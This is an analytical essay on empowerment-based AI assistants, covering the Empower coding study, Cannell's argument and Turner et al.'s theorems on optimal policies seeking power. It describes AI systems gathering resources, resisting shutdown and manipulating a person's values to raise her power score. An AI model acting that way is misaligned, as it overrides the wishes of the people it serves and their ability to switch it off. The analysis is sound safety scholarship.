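The paper also includes a theorem relating effective empowerment to the rewards people obtain, and it discusses practical limits. The assistant must be able to see what the person does, and it learns by trial and error while working with her. If it can restrict its own observations, it might raise its score without helping. Real people might also behave differently from the programs that simulated them in the tests.

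### Completing the obvious

Ellis, Myers and colleagues, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. When she writes boilerplate, the routine code that most programs need, her actions are easy to predict and so carry little information about the future. An assistant could write this part and leave the rest to her. The training method, Empower, works from a collection of programs and needs neither a live partner nor a reward:

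1. It picks a program and cuts it at a random point. The text before the cut represents what the programmer has typed so far.
2. A language model estimates how likely each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the program was, given everything before it.
3. The method multiplies these probabilities together and finds the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. It trains the assistant to suggest that stretch. Where the stretch ends, the programmer takes over.

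Written as a formula, the length of the suggestion is the largest i for which

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

The combined probability has to stay above a threshold of 2 to the power −η. Suppose the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.9 and 0.1. The first three complete a line that starts a loop, and the fourth is the first thing the loop does. The combined probability is 0.84 after three pieces and 0.084 after four. With η at 0.32, the threshold is about 0.8, so the assistant learns to finish the line and stop. With η at 4, the threshold is 0.0625, so the assistant learns to write the fourth piece as well.

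The rule rests on the fact that effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about the person's action. Ellis and colleagues estimate that uncertainty from the probability the model assigns to the text. If the estimate is good, predictable text must have low effective empowerment. But unpredictable text can have low empowerment too, since a variable's name may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

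In the experiments for *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a language model wrote the training text, though the abstract of the 2026 conference version describes it as examples of human-written text. Google's Gemma-3-27B-it attempted one solution to each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and Ellis and colleagues kept the failed attempts. The method would work the same way on programs written by people.

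### A simulated programmer and 18 real ones

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with a language model acting as the programmer. The model wrote up to ten tokens at a time and could accept or reject each of the assistant's suggestions, for up to 50 rounds per problem. They report that Empower increased the model's success rate on difficult coding questions by an average of 192% compared with an assistant given ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of what came next in the code.

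That figure is close to the largest gain in the detailed results, where a simulated programmer solved 28.2% of the problems with Empower and 9.7% with an assistant fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens. Across the three models that served as assistants, the average gain over the same kind of baseline was about 98% with one simulated programmer and 117% with another. In the case with the largest gain, Empower's improvement was only 66% when compared with the assistant before any fine-tuning. The programmer solved 17.0% of the problems with that assistant, so fine-tuning it to write the next 20 tokens had made it less helpful.

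Empower also came first on a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. Each correct solution counts as 0.999 raised to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written), so a programmer who has to read a hundred suggested tokens and write two hundred of her own gets about 0.90 of a point. However, none of the comparisons had the simulated programmer work alone, so they don't show how much Empower or any other assistant helped.

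The abstract of the 2026 version leaves out the simulated programmer and the 192% but keeps the user study. In that study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems, either about a player walking across a grid with lava in it or about a keyboard with unusual keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without extra training and with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

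Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant. If participants had no real preference, a result at least this favourable to Empower would occur about 1.5% of the time. A smaller majority, 61%, said Empower made more relevant suggestions, but that is too close to an even split to mean much in a group of this size.

Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, which is the reported 31% increase. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333, so each participant accepted, on average, roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the other. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, and participants deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

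Ellis and colleagues conclude that people like an assistant that completes only what is obvious. The study can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that people like fewer and shorter interruptions. A comparison with an assistant that made equally few suggestions, chosen in some other way, would help. The suggestions also weren't necessarily obvious, because the threshold η was 4 in the user study, and the method could therefore select a stretch of code to which the model gave a combined probability of only one in sixteen. The published results cover what participants preferred, accepted and deleted, not whether they solved the problem faster or wrote better programs.

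### Predictable choices can matter

Empower assumes that if a model can predict what someone will write, she doesn't need to decide it herself. This is reasonable for most boilerplate, but a predictable choice can still have large consequences. Suppose a programmer is writing a command that deletes a customer's files, and most similar programs don't ask for confirmation first. The assistant suggests leaving out the confirmation step because that is the predictable version. Adding the step might be the most important decision in the program, but the method can't detect this because it measures only how likely each continuation is, not how much would change if she chose another.

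The model that selects the training examples uses the program so far to predict what a programmer will write. It has no access to the problem the program is meant to solve or to any record of the individual programmer. The plain-language summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the training text as what the assistant "is confident every human would write". A programmer with unusual habits would then see suggestions that fit other people's habits. Accepting one takes a single key, which is less effort than writing the code her own way. This could unintentionally make people's code more alike, though the study did not look for this effect.

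In a code editor, the user can at least decline a suggestion. Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to assistants that recognize when a person would predictably take an action and take it for her. If someone has renewed the same insurance policy for nine years, an assistant that renews it automatically in the tenth saves her some trouble, but it also removes the occasion when she might have checked the price and changed her mind. This is the same problem of habit that arises in effective empowerment, except that the assistant now acts on the prediction.

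### Fifteen minutes at a time

The people in these studies used the assistants only briefly. Ellis and colleagues gave each participant 15 minutes per assistant, and the lander players had 50 rounds per copilot. The assistants also looked only a short way ahead, about ten steps in the version that worked on the grids and a single token in the calculation behind Empower. None of the tests let an assistant control anyone's money or affect a friendship, a marriage or a decision to move away. The theoretical worries about which lives the measure favours mostly concern choices about such things, so the experiments offer almost no evidence for or against them.

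The studies also provide little evidence about how assistance changes the person. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots so that players' growing skill would not distort the comparison, but they did not report how well people flew alone afterwards. Ellis and colleagues had participants work without help only before they used the assistants. A person who had learned from the assistant could therefore have produced the same results as one who had come to depend on it.

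## Why more options are said to serve any goal

Nobody has tested an empowering assistant on major life decisions, so the case for trusting one with them rests on theory. Defenders of the approach argue that people with very different goals need much the same things to reach them. Someone who wants to found an orchestra and someone who wants to cure malaria both need money, health and allies. An assistant that helped them get these would be useful to both, even without knowing their goals.

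AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence and usually treat it as a warning. If almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. In a 2022 essay, Cannell argues that, by the same reasoning, an AI designed to seek power for people instead of for itself would help them get whatever they wanted.

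### Cannell's argument

Cannell argues that over the long run, the best plans for nearly all goals look alike, because they all involve staying alive, learning and gaining resources. A person who wants to climb a mountain and a person who wants to write a novel need different things next week, but on his account their best plans over fifty years would be similar. He compares the result to the golden rule, because the AI does for a person what it would want from an assistant if it were in her place and took a long enough view.

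He also argues that the design needs little that an advanced AI wouldn't have anyway. A selfish AI would need a workable way to estimate its own power and a model of the world that includes itself and other people. An altruistic AI could use both to estimate somebody else's power. He therefore expects that any flaw that stopped an AI from empowering people would also stop a selfish AI from empowering itself.

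In the essay, Cannell argues that at least one of four claims must be true: (1) goals don't converge on power in realistic settings, (2) estimates of power are no use to an advanced AI, (3) such an AI won't learn models of itself and others, or (4) the difference between a selfish and an altruistic AI comes down to whose power it maximizes. He finds the first three implausible and concludes that the fourth is true. One reader replied that all four could be false, which seems right. An AI might be excellent at gaining power and modelling people, and being good to them might still require something other than increasing their power.

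The comparison with a selfish AI has another weakness. A selfish AI seeks power to achieve its own goal, so it can detect when more power no longer helps and start using what it has. An empowering assistant can't tell when a person has enough power for her goal, because its designers deliberately left that goal out.

Cannell says the match between power and what a person wants becomes exact only as γ, the number that sets how much the future counts, approaches 1. For the shorter term, he would have the AI learn people's values directly, and he accepts that it would otherwise favour saving over spending. His full proposal therefore includes some goal inference, though he expects short-term wants to be the easy part to infer.

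### One ending or three

A small example shows how an assistant could give good advice without knowing anything about a person's wishes. Suppose a school-leaver can apply to a music college or a university, and an assistant has time to help with only one application. The music college leads to one end state, a career as a musician, while the university leads to three: teacher, accountant and civil servant. The assistant assumes that each career's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the values are independent of one another.

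A single draw from that range averages 1/2. Someone who can see n draws and take the best can expect n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 for three draws. The assistant therefore helps with the university application. This is the right choice three times in four, because each of the four careers is equally likely to be her favourite. Maximizing empowerment leads to the same choice, since empowerment is 0 bits for the music college and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the university.

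Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version of this result. They were studying whether AI systems would seek power for themselves, but the mathematics applies to any agent that knows what it wants and always acts in the best way to get it. They define an agent's power in a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × expected value of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

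V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less when γ is lower. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The expected value averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards. The school-leaver's POWER is 1/2 at the music college and 3/4 at the university if her career is permanent and starts one step after she enrols.

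The main theorem covers an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so that nothing that happens only along the way counts. It compares two sets of lasting outcomes, meaning situations in which the agent could stay, or which it could keep revisiting, for ever. There are two conditions:

- Swapping states in pairs must turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. In the example, swapping "musician" with "teacher" does this.
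- The outcomes in the two sets must not share any states with the other lasting outcomes that could be best for some goal.

The theorem then applies to any reward function. If you reassign the function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the arrangements make it better to end up in the larger set as make it better to end up in the smaller one. Suppose the school-leaver values the four careers at 9, 5, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways of assigning those values, and in 18 of them her favourite career is one of the university's three.

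Turner and colleagues also prove results that hold for every γ, but these need a stricter symmetry, in which everything worth doing after one action has an exact counterpart among the things the agent could do after the other. All the results assume a finite number of states, rewards that depend only on the state, and optimal behaviour. They note that agents in real tasks often can't observe the full state and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

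### Changing the prior or the description

"Most" in this theorem means most rearrangements, each counted once. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice, which matters a great deal for an assistant.

Suppose the assistant learns that the school-leaver has practised the cello for three hours a day since she was eight. It now believes that she wants exactly one career, with a 70% chance that it is music and a 10% chance for each of the others. She has a 0.7 probability of getting what she wants from the music college and 0.3 from the university, so the assistant should help with the music application. The theorem still holds, because there are four ways to arrange these probabilities, each putting the 70% on a different career, and the university is the better choice in all of them except hers.

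The answer can also change without the assistant learning anything about her, if the careers are counted differently. A cellist might object that "musician" is no more a single career than "graduate" is, and list orchestral player, soloist, chamber musician, session musician and composer. The best of five draws averages 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the best of three, so the music college is now the better choice under the original uniform prior. It also has more empowerment, 2.32 bits against 1.58. The theorem now favors the music college too, because the set of five contains a copy of the set of three.

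| What the assistant assumes | Music college | University |
|---|---|---|
| Four careers, values drawn uniformly | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% chance that she wants music | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "Musician" split into five careers, values drawn uniformly | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The top and bottom rows differ only in how finely the musical careers are divided. An assistant that treats all goals alike still needs a list of goals, and its designers have to decide what counts as a separate goal. The assistant is neutral in aim if its designers don't intend to favour accountants over cellists, but whether it is neutral in effect depends on the prior over goals and on the state description.

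### POWER and empowerment are different measures

People who cite this theorem in support of empowerment also have to account for the difference between the two measures. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* criticizes empowerment. In one example, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an even or an odd number of steps, so it never converges as the horizon grows. Another example compares two worlds in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a later one. The agent can choose the two states independently in only one of the worlds, but its empowerment is the same in both at every horizon.

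Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring influence over the whole sequence of states could fix this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of that kind, and it gives a board of useless switches a higher score than free movement between four places a person might want to go.

The two measures can also rank risky choices differently. Suppose an assistant can give someone ten options for certain, or take a gamble that leaves her with 300 options half the time and one option the other half. The certain offer gives 3.32 bits of empowerment and the gamble averages 4.11, so an assistant that maximizes expected empowerment gambles. But if her values are uniform draws, the certain offer gives her an expected best of 0.91 and the gamble only 0.75. Once she has plenty of options, more are unlikely to include anything much better, but each doubling still adds a full bit. The gamble would be the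 better choice under another prior that also treats all outcomes alike, in which she wants exactly one outcome out of a thousand and the assistant has no idea which.

Even seeking more POWER isn't always the best choice for most goals. The same paper gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, under uniform rewards and with γ at 1. The action leading to less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER offers every lasting outcome worth choosing that the other does, plus at least one extra, but for most goals it is a detour. It still has more POWER because POWER averages over goals, so a large gain for a few can outweigh a small loss for many. In a case like this, an assistant that always steered a person towards more POWER would usually take her on a longer route than her goal required.

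### A minimum for average reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has a theorem about assistance itself. It connects effective empowerment with the reward that people obtain, averaged over the goals they might have:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here e is the constant 2.718, and β measures how strongly the person favours better actions over worse ones. When γ is close enough to 1, the average reward cannot fall below a minimum that rises with effective empowerment. The paper presents this as the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward.

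The proof begins with a person's state far in the future. Far enough ahead, her present action gives information about that state only through her goal, which determines where she spends her time. The action therefore can't give more information about her later state than it gives about her goal. It gives a lot of information about her goal only if she would act very differently with a different goal. The theorem assumes that the more valuable an action is to her, the more likely she is to choose it. Her actions would then differ that much only if the choice made a real difference to her reward, so she must be receiving some of that reward.

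Average reward runs from 0 to 1, and the formula measures information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). An effective empowerment of 0.01 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27 if β is 1, but only 0.027 if β is 10. The guarantee is weaker for someone who chooses well because her actions reveal her goal even when her options differ little in value.

The theorem also guarantees only a minimum. An assistant could raise that minimum while the reward people actually get falls, as long as the reward stays above it. And because the reward is an average over goals, the guarantee can hold even when some goals are served very badly. In the paper, the range of goals can represent either uncertainty about one person or a population of people who want different things. In a population, the average can be good even if the assistant is useless to a minority.

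### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem assumes a uniform prior over goals. Each possible goal divides a fixed amount of value among the states, and every division is equally likely. This assumption excludes any widely shared preference, including the preference for being well over being ill. According to the proof, the argument works for other priors if the objective includes a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. An assistant with that correction would still know nothing about any particular person, but its designers would have to tell it what people generally want.

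Attaching value only to states excludes goals about how a state came about. Suppose one shopkeeper keeps his business open because he promised his father he would, and another because nobody will buy it. If the state includes only the fact that the shop is open, both are in the same state, and an assistant that found a buyer would widen both men's options. Goals such as winning a race without cheating or mending a roof oneself are excluded for the same reason.

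Designers can avoid this by including the history in the state. But ten yes-or-no facts about the past turn every state into 1,024, and the uniform prior spreads its probability over all of them. Under that prior, a kept promise is no more likely to matter to the shopkeeper than which foot he first put on the floor that morning. Somebody would have to decide which parts of the past to record, which is the same as the musician problem but with far more entries.

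The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable, meaning that some way of behaving gives each state a chance of occurring. The proof concludes from this that where a person ends up in the long run doesn't depend on where she is now or what she does next. That is true only if no decision is irreversible, which the assumption looks too weak to guarantee. The school-leaver has some chance of reaching each of the four careers if she might choose either place, but if careers are permanent, her choice settles which of them remain possible. So the theorem doesn't clearly cover irreversible decisions, where an assistant's mistakes would matter most.

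Lastly, the proof assumes that the person acts on her own goals, apart from random slips, whose frequency is described by β. Someone who drinks coffee every morning while wishing she could give it up doesn't meet this assumption. Defenders of empowerment cite people like her as an objection to goal inference. Their method can run without assuming anything about why she acts as she does, but the proof that it helps her still requires that she act on her goals.

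### A box that scrambles every action

A reader of Cannell's essay described a way to maximize a person's control without serving any of her wishes. An AI seats her in front of a box that encrypts everything she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different universe, so her actions carry an enormous amount of information about the future, but she doesn't know which action leads to which universe.

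Empowerment doesn't measure whether a person knows which action leads to which outcome. Suppose an AI replaces the four doors in the hall with four unlabelled buttons, each permanently wired to a different room. The woman's empowerment is still 2 bits, because the button she presses determines which room she enters. If each room's value to her is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, she can expect 4/5 when she knows which button opens which room, but only 1/2 when she has to guess. She would soon learn the wiring of four buttons, but she would never learn a mapping hidden by good encryption.

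Effective empowerment doesn't solve this either. If she presses buttons at random because she has no better strategy, her actions still carry 2 bits about where she ends up. The theorem about average reward doesn't apply to her, because it assumes she favours actions according to the reward they will actually bring, and she can't do that without knowing the wiring.

Cannell's essay points out that if an AI measures a person's influence on what she perceives, as the original definition does, it can also raise her score with a mirror or a computer that repeats whatever she types. He proposes measuring her influence on the state of the world instead, using the AI's learned model of the world. This rules out the mirror but not the box, which does change the world.

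Cannell gives a better reply when he discusses planning. Some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone with an internet connection control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that money as already within the person's reach, although they could never work out what to type. He suggests that an AI should instead model how people really think and count only the outcomes they could plausibly bring about.

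Turner and colleagues make the same point about lotteries. Some policy always picks the winning ticket, yet nobody would call that the power to win. They define a version of POWER based on the best plan the agent knows for each goal. In their example, an agent can turn left or right. On the left are two outcomes that are easy to find. On the right are three, but two of them can each be reached only by one action out of 10^(10^10). If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knew how to reach every outcome would expect 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions would expect only 1/2 on the right, so by this definition it has more power on the left.

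By this standard the box gives a person almost no power, because she knows no plan for reaching any particular universe. The reply works, but it changes the measure. To calculate the best plan she knows for each goal, an AI needs a prior, which means a list of goals and a weight for each. Counting bits was attractive because it seemed not to need a prior.

### Ignorance as a reason for treating goals alike

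Cannell argues directly for the uniform prior. Human values are complicated and change, so any error in a model of them grows over time. An AI that properly accounted for this would be almost completely uncertain about what people will want in the distant future. Cannell thinks that empowering people amounts to serving this range of possible wants, at least for a wide class of values. On this view, the uniform prior is appropriate because nobody knows enough to justify a more detailed one.

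The argument is fairly persuasive about people a thousand years from now, but much less so about the period in which anyone now alive will use an assistant. In thirty years the school-leaver may have given up the cello, but she will almost certainly still prefer not to be in pain. Assistants have this kind of information about people, and Turner and colleagues make a similar concession about their own theorem. They say that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under their conditions, but that designers do have other information, because they usually try to choose a good reward function.

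An assistant that knows nothing about a person's goals could still start from many different priors. Philosophers call the rule of giving equal probability to possibilities one can't tell apart the principle of indifference, and a long-standing problem with it is that the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. If the assistant lists four careers, the chance that the school-leaver's favourite is a musical one is 1/4. If it lists the five musical careers separately, the chance is 5/8. If it asks only whether she wants to be a musician, the chance is 1/2. The assistant has no grounds for preferring one of these lists, so whoever wrote its state description makes the choice.

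## Which lives score higher: money, mobility and ties to others

We can use simple arithmetic to test whether empowerment favours people who are rich, mobile and free of ties. Few critics have directly claimed that it does, though Charlie Steiner made the point about money in a comment on Cannell's essay. Researchers who study empowerment among several agents have mostly treated the problems with mobility and ties as engineering faults to fix. Cannell expects an empowering AI to help people gain knowledge, wealth, health, status and influence, which is close to what a critic would predict.

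The table scores some imaginary people, looking one decision ahead, with numbers invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The woman with a coin can buy one of four goods. The musician knows only duets, so if her partner doesn't turn up, her evening ends the same way as if she had stayed at home.

| Life | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a coin and is equally likely to buy any of the four goods | 2 | 2 |
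| Has a coin and will never spend it | 2 | 0 |
| Has spent the coin on a meal | 0 | 0 |
| Can reach eight towns and visits them equally often | 3 | 3 |
| Could reach the same eight towns but always stays at home to care for her father | 3 | 0 |
| Cannot leave her town | 0 | 0 |
| Plans a duet every other evening at random, with a partner who turns up half the time | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Does the same with a partner who always turns up | 1 | 1 |
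| Plays with that partner every evening | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows count only the four purchases as outcomes. Treating an unspent coin as a fifth outcome would add 0.32 bits.

Individual power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose, is calculated from a list of goals a person might have. It squares her chance of attaining each goal, after a discount for delay, then adds up the squares and takes the logarithm. If every outcome in the table is a possible goal and delay doesn't matter, individual power matches the figures in the first column. For example, the musician with the unreliable partner can certainly have an evening at home and has a 50% chance of a duet, so she scores log₂(1 + 0.25), or 0.32 bits.

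### Money that nobody spends

How much a coin adds depends on whether the state description records the order of purchases. Without the order, a woman with ten coins can fill her basket in 286 ways, which gives 8.16 bits, and the tenth coin adds only 0.38 of them. With the order, she has about a million possible outcomes, which gives 20 bits, and every coin adds 2 bits, however many she already has. Heitzig and Potham find it plausible that power rises linearly with money when people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

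An assistant that looks further ahead will also find a wider gap between rich and poor. If she can make only one purchase a month, her ten coins give her 2 bits over a single month, the same as one coin would. Over ten months they give her 8.16 or 20 bits, while somebody with one coin still has 2.

Spending money removes the empowerment it gave her unless the purchase brings new options. A meal leaves her with nothing further to choose, whereas a bicycle that brings eight villages within reach raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 3. An assistant that judged purchases by the options left afterwards would approve of the bicycle and oppose the meal. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), which applies empowerment to characters in computer games, predicts that the method will work in any game where progress towards a goal also brings more options, such as by accumulating resources or collecting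 better weapons. Some activities in life also bring more options, such as training for a job, but others, such as giving presents or burying one's parents, do not.

Steiner objects that an AI whose only objective is to make a person powerful is indifferent to what she might do with her power, and has a reason to oppose her using it, because using power tends to reduce it. The AI would do best by persuading or altering her until she wanted power for its own sake. He compares people's values to rivers that all flow into the same ocean, where a person no longer knows which river she came down.

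An assistant could discourage spending by blocking purchases or by talking her out of them, but only the second is likely to preserve her empowerment score. If the assistant blocks every purchase, the coin can't buy anything, and a calculation that includes the assistant's own behaviour gives it 0 bits. If the assistant instead persuades her never to want to spend the coin, she still could, so she keeps all 2 bits of empowerment permanently. The objection therefore does apply to channel capacity, in the form that Steiner feared most.

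It does not apply to effective empowerment in the same way, because a woman who never spends scores zero. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would even prefer her to spend a given coin sooner, since the formula gives less weight to later moments. But it would also favour some purchases over others. With γ at 0.9, the random delay in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is a single step only one time in ten. If she buys one of four coats and keeps it, any later moment reveals her choice, and the purchase carries 2 bits. If she buys one of four meals and the meal leaves a trace for just one step, the purchase carries 0.2 bits. (Photographing the meal would help, provided the description included her photographs.)

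### Cannell's three replies

Cannell accepts that his AI would lean towards saving, but his first reply is that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. He says that money spent on an evening with friends becomes social influence, and that a tourist who pays for a submarine trip gains knowledge and a good story. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception.

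This reply works when the friend's later help adds more to her score than the dinner takes away. If the dinner costs one coin, or 2 bits, the friend must later be able to help her do any of more than four new things. But the assistant would then approve of the dinner because the friend is useful. A friend who is dying can't help her with anything later, so dinner with him scores the same as the meal she eats alone.

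Steiner made a related point using music. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed that a taste for surprising compressibility, meaning patterns that turn out to have a short description, could explain human values such as the love of music. Steiner answers that music is compressible, but a machine searching for the most compressible thing it could find would not end up with music. By the same reasoning, friendship may bring influence, but a person who wanted as much influence as possible would pick different friends.

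Cannell's second reply is that designers can adjust the discount rate to match a person's own impatience. Suppose the coin gives her 2 bits for every month she holds it, and nothing once she has spent it on a meal. With γ at 0.9, keeping it for ever adds up to 20 bits and spending it after the first month adds up to 2. With γ at 0.5, the totals are 4 and 2. The gap shrinks as the assistant becomes more impatient, but keeping the coin scores higher at every value of γ above zero, because the meal doesn't give her any options in the short term either. The discount rate affects only the choice between having options now and later, such as a bicycle this summer or a training course that leads to better jobs in three years. Cannell describes the adjustment in similar terms, as giving up some long-term options or wealth for some in the short term.

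With individual power, a low enough discount factor can reverse the result, because a goal she has already attained still counts in full. Suppose her possible goals are to stay alive and to own each of the four goods. Before the purchase, being alive counts as 1. Each good is one step away and counts as 0.81, the square of a discount factor of 0.9. The total is 4.24, or 2.08 bits. After she buys a coat, the total is 2, or 1 bit, so she loses about half as much as she would on the capacity measure. If the discount factor is below 0.5, buying the coat raises her score, but an assistant that impatient would barely count anything more than a few steps away.

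Cannell's third reply resolves the meal example by relying on learned values for the short term. The assistant learns that she enjoys good food and lets that outweigh 2 bits of empowerment. Someone still has to decide how many bits a dinner is worth, just as the lander experiment needed a weight for its empowerment bonus.

The reply is weaker for marriages, children and houses near one's mother. People want these things strongly, but they last for decades, so Cannell's division would treat them mainly as long-term matters. In those, the AI chooses what gives a person more power, not what it has learned the person wants. The assistant would therefore be guided least by people's wishes in the decisions that matter most to them.

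Heitzig and Potham sketch a mixture of empowerment and goal inference that doesn't need a border between short and long term. Their measure normally weights all possible goals equally. An assistant could instead weight each goal by its current estimate of how likely the user is to have it, and designers could set how quickly those estimates change. If they never change, the result is pure empowerment, and if they change quickly, it is close to goal inference. This seems to me a more promising repair than Cannell's, though both work by giving up some of the claim to be goal-agnostic.

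Cannell also rejects Steiner's prediction that such an AI would want to replace a person's aims, arguing that it has no reason to prefer one long-term aim to another. But he concedes that it might have a reason to change the person's discount rate to match its own. Someone who would rather enjoy her money at forty than at eighty might well see that as a change in her values.

### Eight towns and a carer

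*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a computer-controlled companion for the player of a simple dungeon game. The companion's own empowerment was particularly low at the edges and corners of rooms and in the corridor between them, because many different sequences of moves there end in the same few places. If the companion had followed only its own empowerment, it would have gone to the middle of the room and avoided the corridor. A village with a single road out is like the corridor, so its residents score lower than people near a railway junction.

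A longer horizon reduces the difference that mobility makes. Someone with a car might reach eight towns within an hour, while her neighbour can reach only two by bus, which gives them 3 bits and 1 bit of empowerment respectively. Given a week, the neighbour can also reach all eight, so both have 3 bits. By contrast, the advantage of having ten coins rather than one grows as the horizon lengthens. An assistant that planned years ahead would therefore give less weight to whether its user had a car and more to her bank balance.

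Illness lowers the score too, if the designers model it. In the dungeon game, a character could act normally until its health reached zero, so a companion that looked only two steps ahead didn't protect the player from an injury that wasn't yet fatal. Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the companion's model of the game so that a character's actions failed more often as its health fell. In the hall with four doors, a woman whose attempts to leave fail half the time has 1 bit instead of 2. Modeling illness this way gives an assistant a reason to look after people's health, which most of them would welcome, but it also scores a chronically ill person's life below an otherwise identical healthy one.

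The carer in the table could leave but never would. Channel capacity gives her 3 bits, the same as the woman who visits all eight towns, so staying does not lower her score. But her score comes entirely from places she will never go. An assistant could raise it to 3.17 bits by finding her a ninth town, while helping her lift her father out of bed would add nothing if the description lists only towns. Capacity also treats leaving as open to her although it would mean abandoning him, so it does not record what she means if she says she can't leave.

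Her effective empowerment is zero, and no assistant can raise it while she always stays, because building another road wouldn't change her choice. She would score 3 bits if she picked a town at random each morning.

van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, describe the same problem among software agents. An agent rewarded for the influence it actually has on others has a reason to keep varying its behaviour even after it has found a good strategy, whereas a reward for potential influence, or capacity, leaves it free to settle down. In one of their tests, agents that received a reward for potential influence succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents rewarded for actual influence. The methods differed in other ways as well, so the gap doesn't prove the explanation,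 but it is in the expected direction.

A more detailed state description raises the carer's score. If it also records how she and her father spend the afternoon, and she is equally likely to cook with him, read to him, play cards or take him into the garden, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. She can score above zero while always choosing to live in the same place, as long as she varies something else that the designers included in the description.

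A person's individual power depends on the designers' model of how she would behave if she had a given goal. If she would go to whichever town she wanted to visit, she scores close to 3 bits. But Heitzig and Potham suggest a model in which people sometimes choose deliberately and sometimes follow habits that reflect social norms. If habit keeps her at home nine days in ten, whatever her goal, then with a daily discount factor of 0.99 her power falls only from 2.97 bits to 2.76, because she would still reach the town eventually. With a factor of 0.5, it falls from 1.46 bits to 0.08.

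A modeller can therefore make her appear powerful or almost powerless by classing her devotion as a goal or as a habit. If the modeller classes it as a habit, an assistant has a reason to free her from it. Some people care for a parent only because everyone expects it of them, and if she is one of them she might be grateful. If not, she might be appalled, and her behaviour looks the same from outside in both cases.

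### Partners and friends

Being close to someone can itself reduce options. In the dungeon game, the player and the companion each scored lower when they stood side by side, because each blocked some of the other's moves. Guckelsberger and colleagues note that this alone would have driven the two apart. They kept the pair together by also rewarding the companion for its potential influence on what the player would perceive next. In the standard settings, the player's empowerment had a weight of 0.5, this influence 0.3 and the companion's own empowerment 0.2. With those weights, the companion followed the player into the corridor it would otherwise have avoided. The evidence is only a handful of hand-built scenes, but in them the companion stayed close because of the extra term in the objective.

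The musician's score depends heavily on her partner. When an evening passes without a duet, an observer can't tell whether she stayed at home or he failed to come. Her choice therefore carries at most 0.32 bits of information, which she reaches by trying for a duet on two evenings in five. If he came nine times in ten, the maximum would be 0.76 bits. A single piece she could play alone would give her 1 bit.

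The unreliable partner would have to offer her a choice of four duets to match that solo piece. If he always came, the same four duets would give her 2.32 bits, more than her solo piece. A tie therefore reduces a person's power when the other person is unpredictable, but can increase it when the other person is dependable and makes new things possible. Including his calendar in the state description also helps. If it shows that he is free on half the evenings, she has 1 bit on those evenings and none on the others, an average of 0.5.

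Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion about promises. In their framework, a robot that could commit in advance to how it will act would generally do so, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. They also expect a robot to follow social norms that help people reach their goals. A promise from the musician's partner could help her in the same way, raising her score from 0.32 bits to 1 bit if he kept it.

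Experiments by van der Heiden and colleagues support the idea that responsive partners give each other more control. In one task, three agents had to reach three separate landmarks without being told who should go where. A standard training method succeeded 80.5% of the time. Adding a reward for joint empowerment (the information that the agents' combined actions could carry about the next state) raised this to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%. In another task, a speaker guided a listener to a landmark. Rewarding the listener for being open to the speaker's influence made no real difference in the easy version (91.1% against 92.0%), but raised success in the hard version from 40.5% to 61.1%.

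These agents were programs that had trained together and also received a reward for the task itself. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't measure whether a partner's reaction is good, so they rely on the task reward to select useful reactions. An assistant that pursued only empowerment would have no task reward to select them.

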